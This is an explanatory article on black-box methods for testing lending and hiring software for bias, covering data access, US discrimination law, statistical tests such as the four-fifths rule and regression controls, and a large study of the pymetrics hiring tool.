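# Black-Box Tests for Bias in Algorithmic Decision Systems

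## Black boxes, bias and ground truth

Black-box testing for bias checks whether a decision system disadvantages some group of people, using only the system's inputs and outputs. A decision system is software that classifies, scores or ranks people or their content. Banks use such software to choose borrowers, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and social networks to order the posts in a feed. Specialists write the rules of some systems by hand. Other systems get their rules from machine learning, which extracts patterns from past cases. If the people who decided those cases held women or older applicants to a stricter standard, the extracted rules will probably do the same. Because software applies the same rules to everyone it assesses, a biased system can harm many more people than a single prejudiced loan officer.

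Hand-written rules have an advantage for a person who suspects unfair treatment, because the people who wrote them can explain and defend them. When a system learns its rules through training, even its developers may be unable to explain or defend them. The difference matters little to an outsider, who usually can't see the rules in either case.

### What an outsider can see

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists trade secrets, the privacy of personal data, and security as reasons for companies to keep the inside of a system closed. Statutes sometimes protect this secrecy. California's consumer privacy act requires some businesses to conduct risk assessments but does not require them to reveal trade secrets when they do. Journalists and researchers who examine a company without telling it get no cooperation from it.

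Cen and Alur point out that the same training data or design can produce many different finished models, so an auditor who has read either still does not know how the system in use behaves. Feeding inputs to the finished system and recording the outputs shows this directly. Cen and Alur compare this query access, which lets auditors choose the inputs, to crash-testing a car. In this analogy, an auditor who can also read the model's internal parameters can inspect every component of the car.

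Black boxes are not all equally dark, though, and what a tester may conclude depends on which of four situations applies.

Sometimes a tester can see only a system's outputs, such as a list of approved borrowers with no record of what they submitted. If the list looks strange, the tester cannot tell whether the cause is unusual applications or a fault in the system. Such a list can justify asking questions, but not much more.

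A tester can see only some of the inputs to a social network's feed. The tester can open an account with a chosen age and sex and record what the feed shows, but the platform may also rank posts using signals that the tester cannot see. The test can then establish that the visible inputs and the outputs are correlated, but not that a visible input caused the change, because a hidden one could have.

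Most tests for bias assume that the tester can see every input and its resulting output, and so can study the relation between them. The evidence is stronger if the tester can also choose the inputs. The tester can then change one input while holding the rest fixed, and any change in the output comes from that input or from randomness in the system.

Finally, a system can be open and still be a black box in practice. Anyone may be able to download the parameters of a large neural network, but no one can work out how it reaches its decisions by reading them. Testers can use every test that relies on fully visible inputs and outputs, and can add methods that examine the internals.

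Testers must judge where the black box ends. In *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that so-called automated systems rarely operate without any human judgement, and that hiring involves successive stages of sourcing, screening, interviewing and selection. A tester who sees only the final job offers cannot tell which stage produced a disparity.

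### Five symbols

Five symbols represent the quantities that matter in a test. They follow the notation of *Classification*, another chapter of the textbook, and have the following meanings for a lender.

- A is the protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts unequal treatment. With two groups, A takes the value a or b.
- X stands for all the other inputs, such as income, existing debts and postcode.
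- R is the score, the number that the system computes before it applies any cut-off.
- Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the decision: 1 for approve, 0 for refuse.
- Y is the outcome, what actually happened or was true: 1 if the borrower repays, 0 if not.

Many systems get from the score to the decision with a cut-off t:

Ŷ = 1 if R > t, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise.

The vertical bar means "among", so P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the approval rate among members of group a. The notation doesn't specify whether the system uses both A and X as inputs or X alone.

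The technical literature varies in which outcome it labels 1, so it helps to check before interpreting a "false positive". Work on predicting defaults often labels default as 1, so a false positive is a good borrower whom the lender turned away. If 1 means repayment, a false positive is someone who got the loan and did not pay it back.

### Bias and unlawful discrimination

Bias, in the statistical sense, is a deviation from a standard. An employer who invites applicants with good references more often than others is biased towards good references, but this is generally considered acceptable. The term therefore means little without a stated standard. Tests of decision systems normally use some form of equality between groups as the standard, such as equal approval rates or equal error rates.

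Unlawful discrimination is narrower because it requires a protected attribute and a setting in which the law forbids unequal treatment on that attribute. Both vary. In Germany, a private shop may generally admit only women, while an employer who picked staff by sex would break the law. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 protects marital status and the receipt of public assistance, neither of which is protected by Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination.

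American lawyers distinguish two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a protected attribute in a decision. Disparate impact is the unequal effect of a practice that looks neutral, whatever anyone intended. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe how courts handle both in *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, using employment as the example. In a typical treatment case, a rejected applicant shows that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and lost a position that stayed open or went to someone outside the group. The employer must then offer a legitimate reason for rejecting her, and she must prove that the reason is a pretext. Much of the argument is about what the employer would have done if her protected attribute had been different and everything else the same.

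An impact case begins with a gap in selection rates, the shares of each group that receive the favourable decision. The employer can reply with a business justification, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would have served the employer's aims with less discriminatory effect. The doctrine goes back to a case about a company that introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the new civil rights law came into force. It can be understood as a way to detect well-hidden intent through its visible effects.

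A black-box tester can contribute to both kinds of case. The tester can examine outputs for a gap in selection rates and alter inputs to see whether the system responds to A. Neither method can reveal what the developers intended. Cen and Alur acknowledge this limitation, which matters because the legal system often weighs intent.

Computer scientists borrowed the two legal terms but simplified them. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) define treatment disparity as an algorithm formally treating members of protected groups differently, and impact disparity as outcomes differing between groups, even unintentionally. In court, a measured gap is at most the first of three steps, and these definitions omit the other two, the business justification and the search for alternatives. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in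 *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to a similar simplification, in which researchers took a single part of the US law, a yardstick for comparing selection rates, and turned it into "the disparate impact metric".

The two ideals can also conflict. Lipton and colleagues note that a developer can equalise impact by deliberately treating the groups differently, for instance with a lower cut-off for group b. This conflict is now before the courts. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, and Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the lenders' complaint that the rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices.

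Federal policy has moved the other way. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the US consumer-finance regulator, took effect on 21 July 2026 and removed disparate impact from the regulation that implements the credit statute. The National Consumer Law Center, which criticizes the change, links it in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* to an April 2025 executive order that directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact throughout their work. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the credit rule on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Disparate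 impact is more secure in employment law, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and an agency cannot repeal a statute. The same gap in outputs may therefore carry much more legal weight in one American forum than in another.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Deleting A from a system's inputs does not prevent the system from using the information in A, because other inputs carry the same information. A proxy is an unprotected input that gives information about a protected attribute, as a postcode can about race.

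Proxies need not be individually strong. *Classification* notes that, at the time of writing, visiting pinterest.com had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States, far too small to identify anyone's gender. A browsing history contains many such weak signals, which together support a fairly accurate guess. With enough inputs, the protected attribute is generally redundant, so a system retrained without it can compute essentially the same function from what remains. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training uses any available information that improves accuracy.

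Facebook removed age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, zip code and other data from the algorithm that assembles certain audiences for advertisers. Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021), who taught the case in a Stanford course, say the change made the process fairer but hardly changed the distribution of outcomes.

Removing a protected attribute from a model's inputs can hurt the group the removal was meant to help. In a hiring example in Gradient Institute's *Ignorance isn't bliss*, retraining a model on experience alone, without gender, lowered its accuracy from 77% to 74%, and it selected a smaller share of women. This can happen when the same input predicts different performance for men and women. For example, if women with five years' experience do better in the job than men with the same experience, only a model that uses gender can take that into account.

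A lender's assurance that its software never receives A is therefore very weak evidence that the software has no unequal effects. If the lender has also deleted A from its records, outsiders lose the simplest way to measure those effects.

### Oracles, tests and audits

A tester must know the right output to call an output wrong. Software engineers call any source of that knowledge an oracle. Ground truth is one kind of oracle. It is a record of outcomes that people accept as correct, and it covers only the cases in the record.

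The oracle problem is that no source of correct answers exists for most of the inputs a system could receive. One cause is the number of possible inputs, since a form with just twenty yes-or-no questions allows more than a million different applications. Another is that no fact settles some decisions, such as which of fifty candidates deserved the interview. Lending decisions are easier to check than hiring decisions because a borrower either repays or does not, but repayment records cover only the people who got loans. Ground truth can also contain errors that affect one group more than others.

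Some tests do not need an oracle. They compare outputs across groups, or measure how an output responds to a change in A, without checking whether any given decision was right. A target such as equal approval rates is not an oracle in this sense, because it does not determine the right decision for a single application. Without an oracle, a gap between groups may be due to differences in Y that the tester cannot see.

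A test is a single check of a system's behaviour under stated conditions and against a stated requirement. An audit is the whole investigation, which includes getting access, collecting and cleaning the data, running one or more tests, and reporting the results. It also involves decisions beyond which figures to compute. For example, New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools by an independent auditor, and the city's rules list the figures to compute. But Cen and Alur find that the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the entire hiring process around it. Social scientists use "audit study" to mean an experiment with matched pairs of people or applications, which counts as one test under the definitions used here.

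### An invented lender

A hypothetical lender illustrates how the tests differ. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, computes a score R for every applicant, and approves those who clear its cut-off. Because the lender is hypothetical, the table can include whether the people it refused would have repaid, which no real lender knows.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
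| Would repay (Y = 1) | 700 | 600 |
| Would not repay (Y = 0) | 300 | 400 |
| Approved (Ŷ = 1) | 600 | 450 |
| Approved and repays | 540 | 414 |
| Approved and does not repay | 60 | 36 |
| Refused (Ŷ = 0) | 400 | 550 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 160 | 186 |
| Refused and would not have repaid | 240 | 364 |

The table treats each applicant's outcome as unaffected by the lender's decision. In practice, a high interest rate can push a borrower into default.

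Real testers see only part of such a table. A journalist who obtains decisions and group membership gets the rows for applicants, approvals and refusals. The lender's records also show whether the 600 and 450 approved borrowers repaid, but no one's records show that 160 and 186 of the refused applicants would have repaid. If the lender does not record A, the two columns become one, with 2,000 applicants and 1,050 approvals. No row shows whether the software takes A as an input, because a system that uses A and one that never receives it could produce the same counts. The following sections use the same lender's numbers, but each method works from a different part of the table or adds evidence that the table lacks.

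## Choosing a test by what can be observed

Testers can rarely choose the ideal test for bias, because the data they can get usually rules out most of the options.

Before looking at the data, a tester needs a claim that the data could refute. Krafft (2024), in *Black-Box Analysis of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems*, also advises checking that the software could have caused the problem. In Krafft's example, a human resources manager uses software only to check applicants' spelling, then rejects women after looking at their photographs, so testing the software would not reveal the discrimination.

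### Five questions about the data

Five questions then narrow the choice:

1. Do the records show which group each person belongs to?
2. Do they show how the cases turned out?
3. If so, do they cover everyone or only the people the system accepted?
4. Can the tester submit inputs and see the outputs?
5. Does a comparable second system exist?

Testers first need to know whether they can observe group membership, because nearly every comparison between groups depends on it. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of fairness measures, the standard measures do not work directly on incomplete demographic data. A tester can sometimes infer a person's group from other details, but audit rules may not allow it. Cen and Alur note that New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools exclude inferred race and sex, so applicants who left those boxes blank drop out of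 the analysis. An employer with thousands of applications may therefore have too few usable ones for an audit. Testers who can submit invented applications avoid this problem because they choose each applicant's group.

Without outcomes, a tester can compare decisions but not mistakes. Complete outcomes are easiest to get when software automates a judgement that people can repeat. If a system flags harassment in online comments, for example, reviewers can label a sample of both flagged and unflagged comments.

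Lenders are in a worse position because the decision being tested determines which outcomes anyone sees, which is called the selective labels problem. A tester who ignored this problem and calculated the share of good borrowers that the lender approved would get 100% for both groups, because only approved applicants have repayment records.

The choice of test also depends on whether the tester sees scores or only decisions. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) compares auditors who see decisions, scores, or logits, the raw numbers that some models convert into probabilities in their last step. It defines compliance by the gap in final decisions, so it treats audits of scores and logits as proxies. Two groups can have the same average score but very different approval rates if many members of one group fall just below the cut-off.

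Query access lets a tester examine cases that are not in the records. New York's rules let auditors do this only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result.

Even a tester who has no outcome data can learn something by comparing the system with a second one, such as a competitor's product, an older version of the same software, or a panel of human experts. This comparison comes last because a disagreement between two systems does not show which one is wrong.

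Suppose a consumer group persuades some of the invented lender's applicants to share their sex and the decisions they received. The group can then compare approval rates by sex, though the volunteers may not be typical applicants. If the lender's website gives instant decisions, the group can also submit matched applications. It cannot compare repayment without the lender's records.

### The tests side by side

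The table below combines two published classifications. *Testing discrimination in practice*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sorts tests into eleven rows by the notion of fairness they examine and the access they require. *Accountability of AI-based Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (Hauer, 2024) sorts them mainly by practical conditions, such as whether the tester has an oracle. In the table, "outputs" means scores or decisions.

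| Test | What the tester must observe | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-rate comparison | A and Ŷ | Does the system approve each group equally often? | Differences in Y may explain a gap |
| Regression with controls | A, X and outputs | Do similar people get similar results whatever their group? | The answer depends on the choice of controls, and proxies can hide the use of A |
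| Error-rate test | A, Ŷ, and Y for everyone | Is the system wrong equally often for each group? | Outcomes for refused people are usually missing |
| Calibration test | A, R, and Y for people at each score | Does a score mean the same thing in each group? | Outsiders seldom see R |
| Outcome test | A, and Y for accepted people | Do accepted people from each group turn out equally well? | People far from the cut-off affect the averages, so one cut-off for all can still produce a gap |
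| Threshold test | A, some of X, and Y for accepted people | Did each group face the same cut-off? | The answer depends on a statistical model |
| Experimental approval | A, R, and Y for people accepted regardless of score | How often does the system wrongly refuse members of each group? | Often unethical or impractical |
| Paired test | Outputs for pairs of inputs that the tester writes | Does the output change when only A, or a signal of it, changes? | Misses the effect of proxies that the tester holds fixed |
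| Counterfactual fairness test | A, X, outputs for altered cases, and a causal model | Would the same person have got the same result as a member of the other group? | Different causal models can give different answers |
| Metamorphic test | Outputs for original and altered inputs | Does the output change in the way a stated rule requires? | Someone must first write a sound rule |
| Adversarial search | Outputs for many inputs, each chosen in light of earlier outputs | Does any case exist in which changing A changes the result? | One such case does not show how common the problem is |
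| Differential test | Two systems' outputs for the same inputs | Where do the systems disagree? | Both may have the same bias |

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan start from notions of fairness, so they sometimes list several tests for the same notion. For example, field experiments with matched applicants and regression on past records both test whether a decision maker used the sensitive attribute A. Barocas and colleagues consider regression unreliable for this because the other inputs can reveal A.

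They also include tests of arbitrariness, which do not have to compare groups and are missing from Hauer's list. One study found that judges in Louisiana's juvenile courts gave sentences 7% longer on average in the week after an upset loss by the state university's football team.

Metamorphic tests, adversarial searches and differential tests come from software engineering, and only Hauer lists them. Hauer also considers the work of running a test. Operators update their software, so a test may need to run many times, which is difficult if a person has to examine every disagreement between two systems. Most of the tests need a threshold, because two groups almost never get exactly equal results. Krafft recommends recording the threshold before collecting any results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the results.

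For a lender, the most important difference is how each source handles partial outcomes. Hauer's selection diagram branches only on whether an oracle is available, so it doesn't cover a tester who has repayment records only for approved borrowers. Treating those records as an oracle could produce misleading error rates, but treating the oracle as unavailable would leave 1,050 useful records unused. Krafft's division has the same gap, since it separates analyses that compare outputs with expected answers from those that measure how outputs respond to changed inputs. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan handle this case better because they include the outcome test and the threshold test, which need outcomes only for accepted people.

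### Does counterfactual fairness need an oracle?

Hauer classifies counterfactual fairness inconsistently. A diagram from earlier joint work with Krafft groups it with the measures that need ground truth, but the accompanying text lists it among the tests that are always possible without an oracle. The text is right, because the definition of counterfactual fairness doesn't use ground truth.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a system counterfactually fair if, for every person in group a with other inputs x, and every possible decision y,

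P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←b} = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷ_{A←b} is the decision the system would have made if the same person had belonged to group b. Calculating it requires a causal model, a set of equations that describe how A and unrecorded background factors produce the other inputs. The tester estimates the background factors from the person's details, sets A to b in the equations, and then recalculates the other inputs and the decision.

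The recalculation distinguishes this test from changing one box on a form. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that charges more for red cars. Suppose that drivers of one race choose red cars more often but have no more accidents than anyone else. Changing a driver's race in the causal model then also changes the probability that the car is red, so the insurer fails the test even if it never asks about race.

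The definition of counterfactual fairness does not refer to Y, the true outcome. Kusner and colleagues say that it does not depend on how good the predictions are, and they use outcomes only when they build their own predictor. A lender that refused every applicant would pass. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) nearly equates the criterion with equal selection rates, which can also be checked without outcomes.

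A causal model determines which altered case to compare with the original. It can be confused with an oracle, which identifies the correct decision, because both contain knowledge about the world that the tester cannot get from the system's inputs and outputs. The test requires no repayment data, but it does require a defensible causal model, which even perfect repayment data cannot replace.

### Testing through an intermediary

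A company that refuses to give outsiders query access may still agree to run a test for them. The tester writes a list of inputs, and an intermediary, often a company employee, submits them and returns the outputs. The company does not have to build a secure interface for outsiders, and the number of queries is limited.

Limiting queries protects trade secrets because anyone who collects enough outputs can use them to train a copy of the model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) recommends queries that reveal a lot about bias and little else about the model. The auditor chooses the most informative queries from a prepared pool, and the model's owner controls what the pool can expose. This is a reasonable compromise, but an owner with too much influence over the pool could leave out the cases in which the system is biased.

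An intermediary can run any test whose inputs the tester can write in advance, including paired, metamorphic and differential tests and comparisons of decision rates and error rates. A counterfactual fairness test may take two rounds if the company holds the data needed to fit the causal model. An adversarial search is impractical through an intermediary because each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, and the search may need thousands of queries.

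Test results are less credible when the tester relies on an intermediary. If the invented lender's staff run 500 matched pairs and report no differences, the tester has to trust that they used the current software, submitted every pair and returned the real outputs. Hauer warns that people can manipulate or fake test results, and recommends external auditors for this reason. Even an honest intermediary may submit the file through a system that treats test cases differently. Krafft raises a similar concern about researchers who publish their study software, and compares it to the diesel emissions scandal, in which carmakers installed software that recognised when a car was being tested.

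A result from an intermediary is therefore more convincing when it goes against the company's interests. Staff have little reason to invent a large gap, but a finding of no bias needs some independent check.

### How much access auditors should have

Cen and Alur compare query access with access to the training data, the training procedure, and the model's design without its learned parameters. On the basis of this comparison, they argue that auditors should have at least query access.

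A system's training procedure and design can both reveal something useful. Around 2017, Facebook weighted emoji reactions five times as heavily as a "like" when training its system to rank posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit might have made the company justify the weighting. When X published the design of its recommendation system, the public learned that about half of the posts in a user's feed come from accounts the user does not follow. But auditors can see how a system treats particular people only by examining the finished model.

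Query access also lets auditors test a system before its release and reuse the test after a redesign that keeps the same input and output formats. Cen and Alur also contrast software with hiring managers, who can hide their real preferences when they know an auditor is watching. Black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice only if the auditor queries the system the company actually uses. Cen and Alur go too far by leaving out this condition, and they later list manipulation by companies as a remaining concern.

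To decide when auditors need more, Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor first writes the requirement as a quantity g that must not exceed zero. For equal approval rates with a tolerance η, this is

g = |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)| − η.

With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the invented lender has g = |0.60 − 0.45| − 0.10 = 0.05, so it fails. A real auditor usually has only a sample, and must start with a presumption and test whether the evidence overturns it.

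The auditor's presumption determines who has to produce the evidence. A company benefits from disclosing as little as possible if the auditor presumes that its system complies, but has a reason to open its records if the auditor presumes that it doesn't. New York's law requires "statistically significant" audits without specifying a presumption. Under a presumption of compliance, this requirement makes little sense for a fair tool, because a significant result can only reject the presumption, never confirm it.

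Auditors need more access when the evidence they have could not overturn a false presumption. For selection rates, Cen and Alur think query access is probably enough if the auditor also has a realistic set of applicants. Query access may not be enough to check whether a company has really removed someone's data from a trained model, or to learn how to fix a problem.

Their comparison concerns access to the model, but several tests in the table depend on records about people. An auditor could send the invented lender a million applications without learning whether any borrower repaid. The outcome test needs no queries, only the group and repayment record of each approved borrower, so auditors could not run it under a law that guaranteed query access alone.

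## Comparing decision rates between groups

The simplest test for bias compares how often a system decides in favour of each group. The tester needs to know only each person's group and the decision they received. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) observes that studies of discrimination generally start with this comparison. Most disputes about the test are over which people to compare.

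### Measuring the gap

The invented lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from group a and 450 of 1,000 from group b, so the selection rates are s_a = 0.60 and s_b = 0.45. Testers compare them in two ways:

selection-rate difference = s_a − s_b = 0.15

impact ratio = s_b / s_a = 0.75

With more than two groups, testers divide each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

The difference in selection rates and the impact ratio can rank two systems differently. A lender that approves 3% of group a and 2% of group b has a difference of one percentage point and an impact ratio of 0.67. A second lender that approves 90% and 75% has a difference of 15 points but a better ratio, 0.83, even though it refuses group b two and a half times as often as group a. Reporting the selection rates along with any ratio is safer.

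The best-known threshold for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, from US employment guidelines of 1978. It treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, the employment term for a substantial gap in selection rates that disadvantages a group. The lender's ratio of 0.75 is below the threshold, although the rule covers employment, not lending.

A gap can also arise by chance. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, follow guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, and count a low ratio as adverse impact only if the gap is also statistically significant. They check this with a two-proportion z-test. The test starts by assuming that both groups have the same underlying approval rate, and estimates that rate from all the applicants together:

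p̂ = (600 + 450) / 2,000 = 0.525

It then divides the observed gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance would produce:

z = (s_a − s_b) / √[p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n_a + 1/n_b)] = 0.15 / 0.0223 ≈ 6.7

Here n_a and n_b are the numbers of applicants. By convention, a gap is significant if z is at least 1.96 or at most -1.96, because chance alone would produce such a value about 5% of the time. Chance would produce a z as extreme as 6.7 less than once in ten billion comparisons.

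The z-test helps testers avoid mistaking luck for a real difference, and the ratio helps them avoid treating a small difference as important. If the lender had received only 20 applications from each group and approved 12 and 9, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be 0.95, and the gap could easily be luck. If it had received 100,000 from each group and approved 60% and 59%, z would be about 4.6, but the ratio would be 0.98, and few people would consider the gap important.

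The EEOC plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives November 2026 as the agency's target for a final rule and January 2027 as the effective date. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations in July 2026. A Justice Department opinion had concluded that the guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged race-conscious decisions. If the guidelines are rescinded, private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce the ban on disparate impact in employment, which is in Title VII itself, so employers would still have a reason to measure selection rates.

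### Comparing applicants with similar incomes

A gap in approval rates may reflect a difference between the applicants. Suppose the tester also learns whether each applicant has a high or low income.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| High-income applicants | 700 | 400 |
| High-income applicants approved | 525 (75%) | 300 (75%) |
| Low-income applicants | 300 | 600 |
| Low-income applicants approved | 75 (25%) | 150 (25%) |
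| All applicants approved | 600 (60%) | 450 (45%) |

The lender approves 75% of high earners and 25% of low earners in both groups, so the gap disappears within each income band. Group a gets more loans because more of its members have high incomes.

A table works well for one feature with two values. With twenty features, most cells would contain few applicants or none, so testers use regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. For the lender, a linear regression takes the form

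Ŷ = α + βB + γH + error

where B is 1 for members of group b and 0 for members of group a, and H is 1 for high earners and 0 for low earners. The coefficient β is the gap that remains between applicants with the same income. For these 2,000 applications, α is 0.25, γ is 0.50 and β is 0. If the tester leaves out H, β becomes −0.15, which is the whole of the original gap. Testers often prefer logistic regression for yes-or-no decisions, which models the odds of approval, but they interpret the group coefficient in much the same way.

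When a regression leaves out a relevant feature, β absorbs part of that feature's effect. This is omitted-variable bias. In the linear case, its size is γ multiplied by the difference between the groups in the missing feature:

0.50 × (0.40 − 0.70) = −0.15

Omitting a variable can also hide discrimination. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants in group a and 700 of the 1,000 in group b have high incomes. A lender approves 75% of high earners and 25% of low earners in group a, but only 60% and 10% in group b. Each group receives 450 approvals, so a comparison of overall rates shows no gap.

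Jung and colleagues call omitted-variable bias the rule rather than the exception, because testers can rarely measure everything that influenced a decision. The problem is less severe in one respect for software than for a loan officer. Software can use only its inputs, so a tester who has every input has omitted nothing. The regression can still give a wrong answer if it has the wrong form, for example if it assumes that each extra dollar of income has the same effect when the lender uses a cut-off.

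Some testers use a simpler method, comparing a group's share of favourable decisions with its share of a pool of qualified people. The choice of pool raises the same difficulty as the choice of features in a regression. Group b received 43% of the lender's approvals. It made up 50% of all applicants but only 36% of those with high incomes. The lender therefore seems to disadvantage group b if the pool is all applicants and to favour it if the pool is high-income applicants, even though its approval rates within each income band are the same for both groups.

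### Choosing which features to hold constant

Now suppose the feature in the table is the applicant's district instead of income, with the same numbers. The lender approves 75% of applicants from the north of the city and 25% from the south, and most of group b lives in the south. The gap again disappears within each district, and β is zero. But if district has nothing to do with repayment, the lender is refusing people because of where they live, which mostly harms group b.

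American lenders once did this deliberately by denying mortgages to borrowers in minority neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. A regression that controlled for neighbourhood would have shown no racial discrimination, because lenders used neighbourhood to discriminate.

The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this error included-variable bias. His example, which Jung and colleagues quote, is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the promotion case behind the disparate-impact doctrine. The company had required a high-school diploma since 1955, which excluded many Black employees, and the Supreme Court found that the requirement had little relation to job performance. A regression that controlled for diplomas would have compared Black employees only with white employees who had the same education. It would probably have found a smaller racial gap, even though the plaintiffs were challenging the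 diploma requirement itself.

Testers cannot tell from records of decisions whether a control is legitimate, since the income and district examples have identical numbers. They must know whether the feature matters for the outcome, and how much. Even income can be a bad control if the lender gives it more weight than its effect on repayment justifies. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a similar dispute in which a pay gap between men and women disappears after an employer controls for performance reviews, but this does not explain why men and women receive different reviews.

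Ayres suggested including possible proxies but limiting their coefficients to a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues think such limits are hard to choose and defend, and propose risk-adjusted regression instead. The tester first uses all available information, including the protected attribute, to estimate each person's probability of the outcome, such as repaying a loan. The tester then compares decisions for people in different groups who have the same estimated probability. An applicant's district therefore counts only to the extent that it predicts repayment. Finally, the tester calculates how much an unmeasured factor could change the result.

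In 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011, officers searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon. The usual method, a regression that controls for every available feature, understated the problem because it showed substantially smaller disparities.

Risk-adjusted regression requires outcomes as well as decisions. For the invented lender, a tester would have to assume that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants with the same features. A tester with no outcomes can still report the gap with and without each disputed control, so readers can see how much the control changes it.

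### The pymetrics study

The results of a large study of hiring software depended on which people the researchers compared. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

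Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database by their gameplay. The model gave each new applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the study treats a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Since positions received 2,404 applications on average, an applicant without a recommendation probably had little chance of reaching a human recruiter.

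Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues argue against testing the pooled figures, because discrimination is assessed job by job under US guidelines. They tested each position that had at least 30 applicants with a recorded race, and counted adverse impact when the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was significant.

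| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction accounts for the some significant gaps that hundreds of tests will produce by chance. It removed most of the findings for Hispanic applicants but left 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants. These positions attracted a disproportionate number of applications, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one. If the software had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. The corresponding figure for Asian applicants is 29,320.

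Pooling decisions across jobs hides gaps that run in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of software that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each type of job. The software recommends 70 Black and 50 white applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for finance jobs. Each group receives 100 recommendations from 200 applications, so the pooled impact ratio is 1, but the ratio for finance jobs is 0.6.

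Dividing the data had the opposite effect for the invented lender, where a gap disappeared within each income band. The cases differ because high and low earners applied to the same lender for the same product, whereas each pymetrics position was a separate job with its own applicants. A person whom the software unfairly rejects for a finance job does not benefit when it accepts warehouse applicants more readily. Testers should therefore measure the gap separately for each selection process before they decide which applicant features to hold constant.

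About 60% of the applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers did not try to infer it. They expect that their results understate the total adverse impact, because they could not count affected people who left the question blank and could not test positions where too few people answered it. This is reasonable for the number of people and positions affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who state their race perform differently in the games from those who do not.

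The study also has no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the jobs, so it cannot show whether an employer could have justified a gap or avoided it with a different model. Many applicants lived outside the United States, and London was the most common city in the data. US law may not apply to these applicants, so the four-fifths rule is only a benchmark for their applications.

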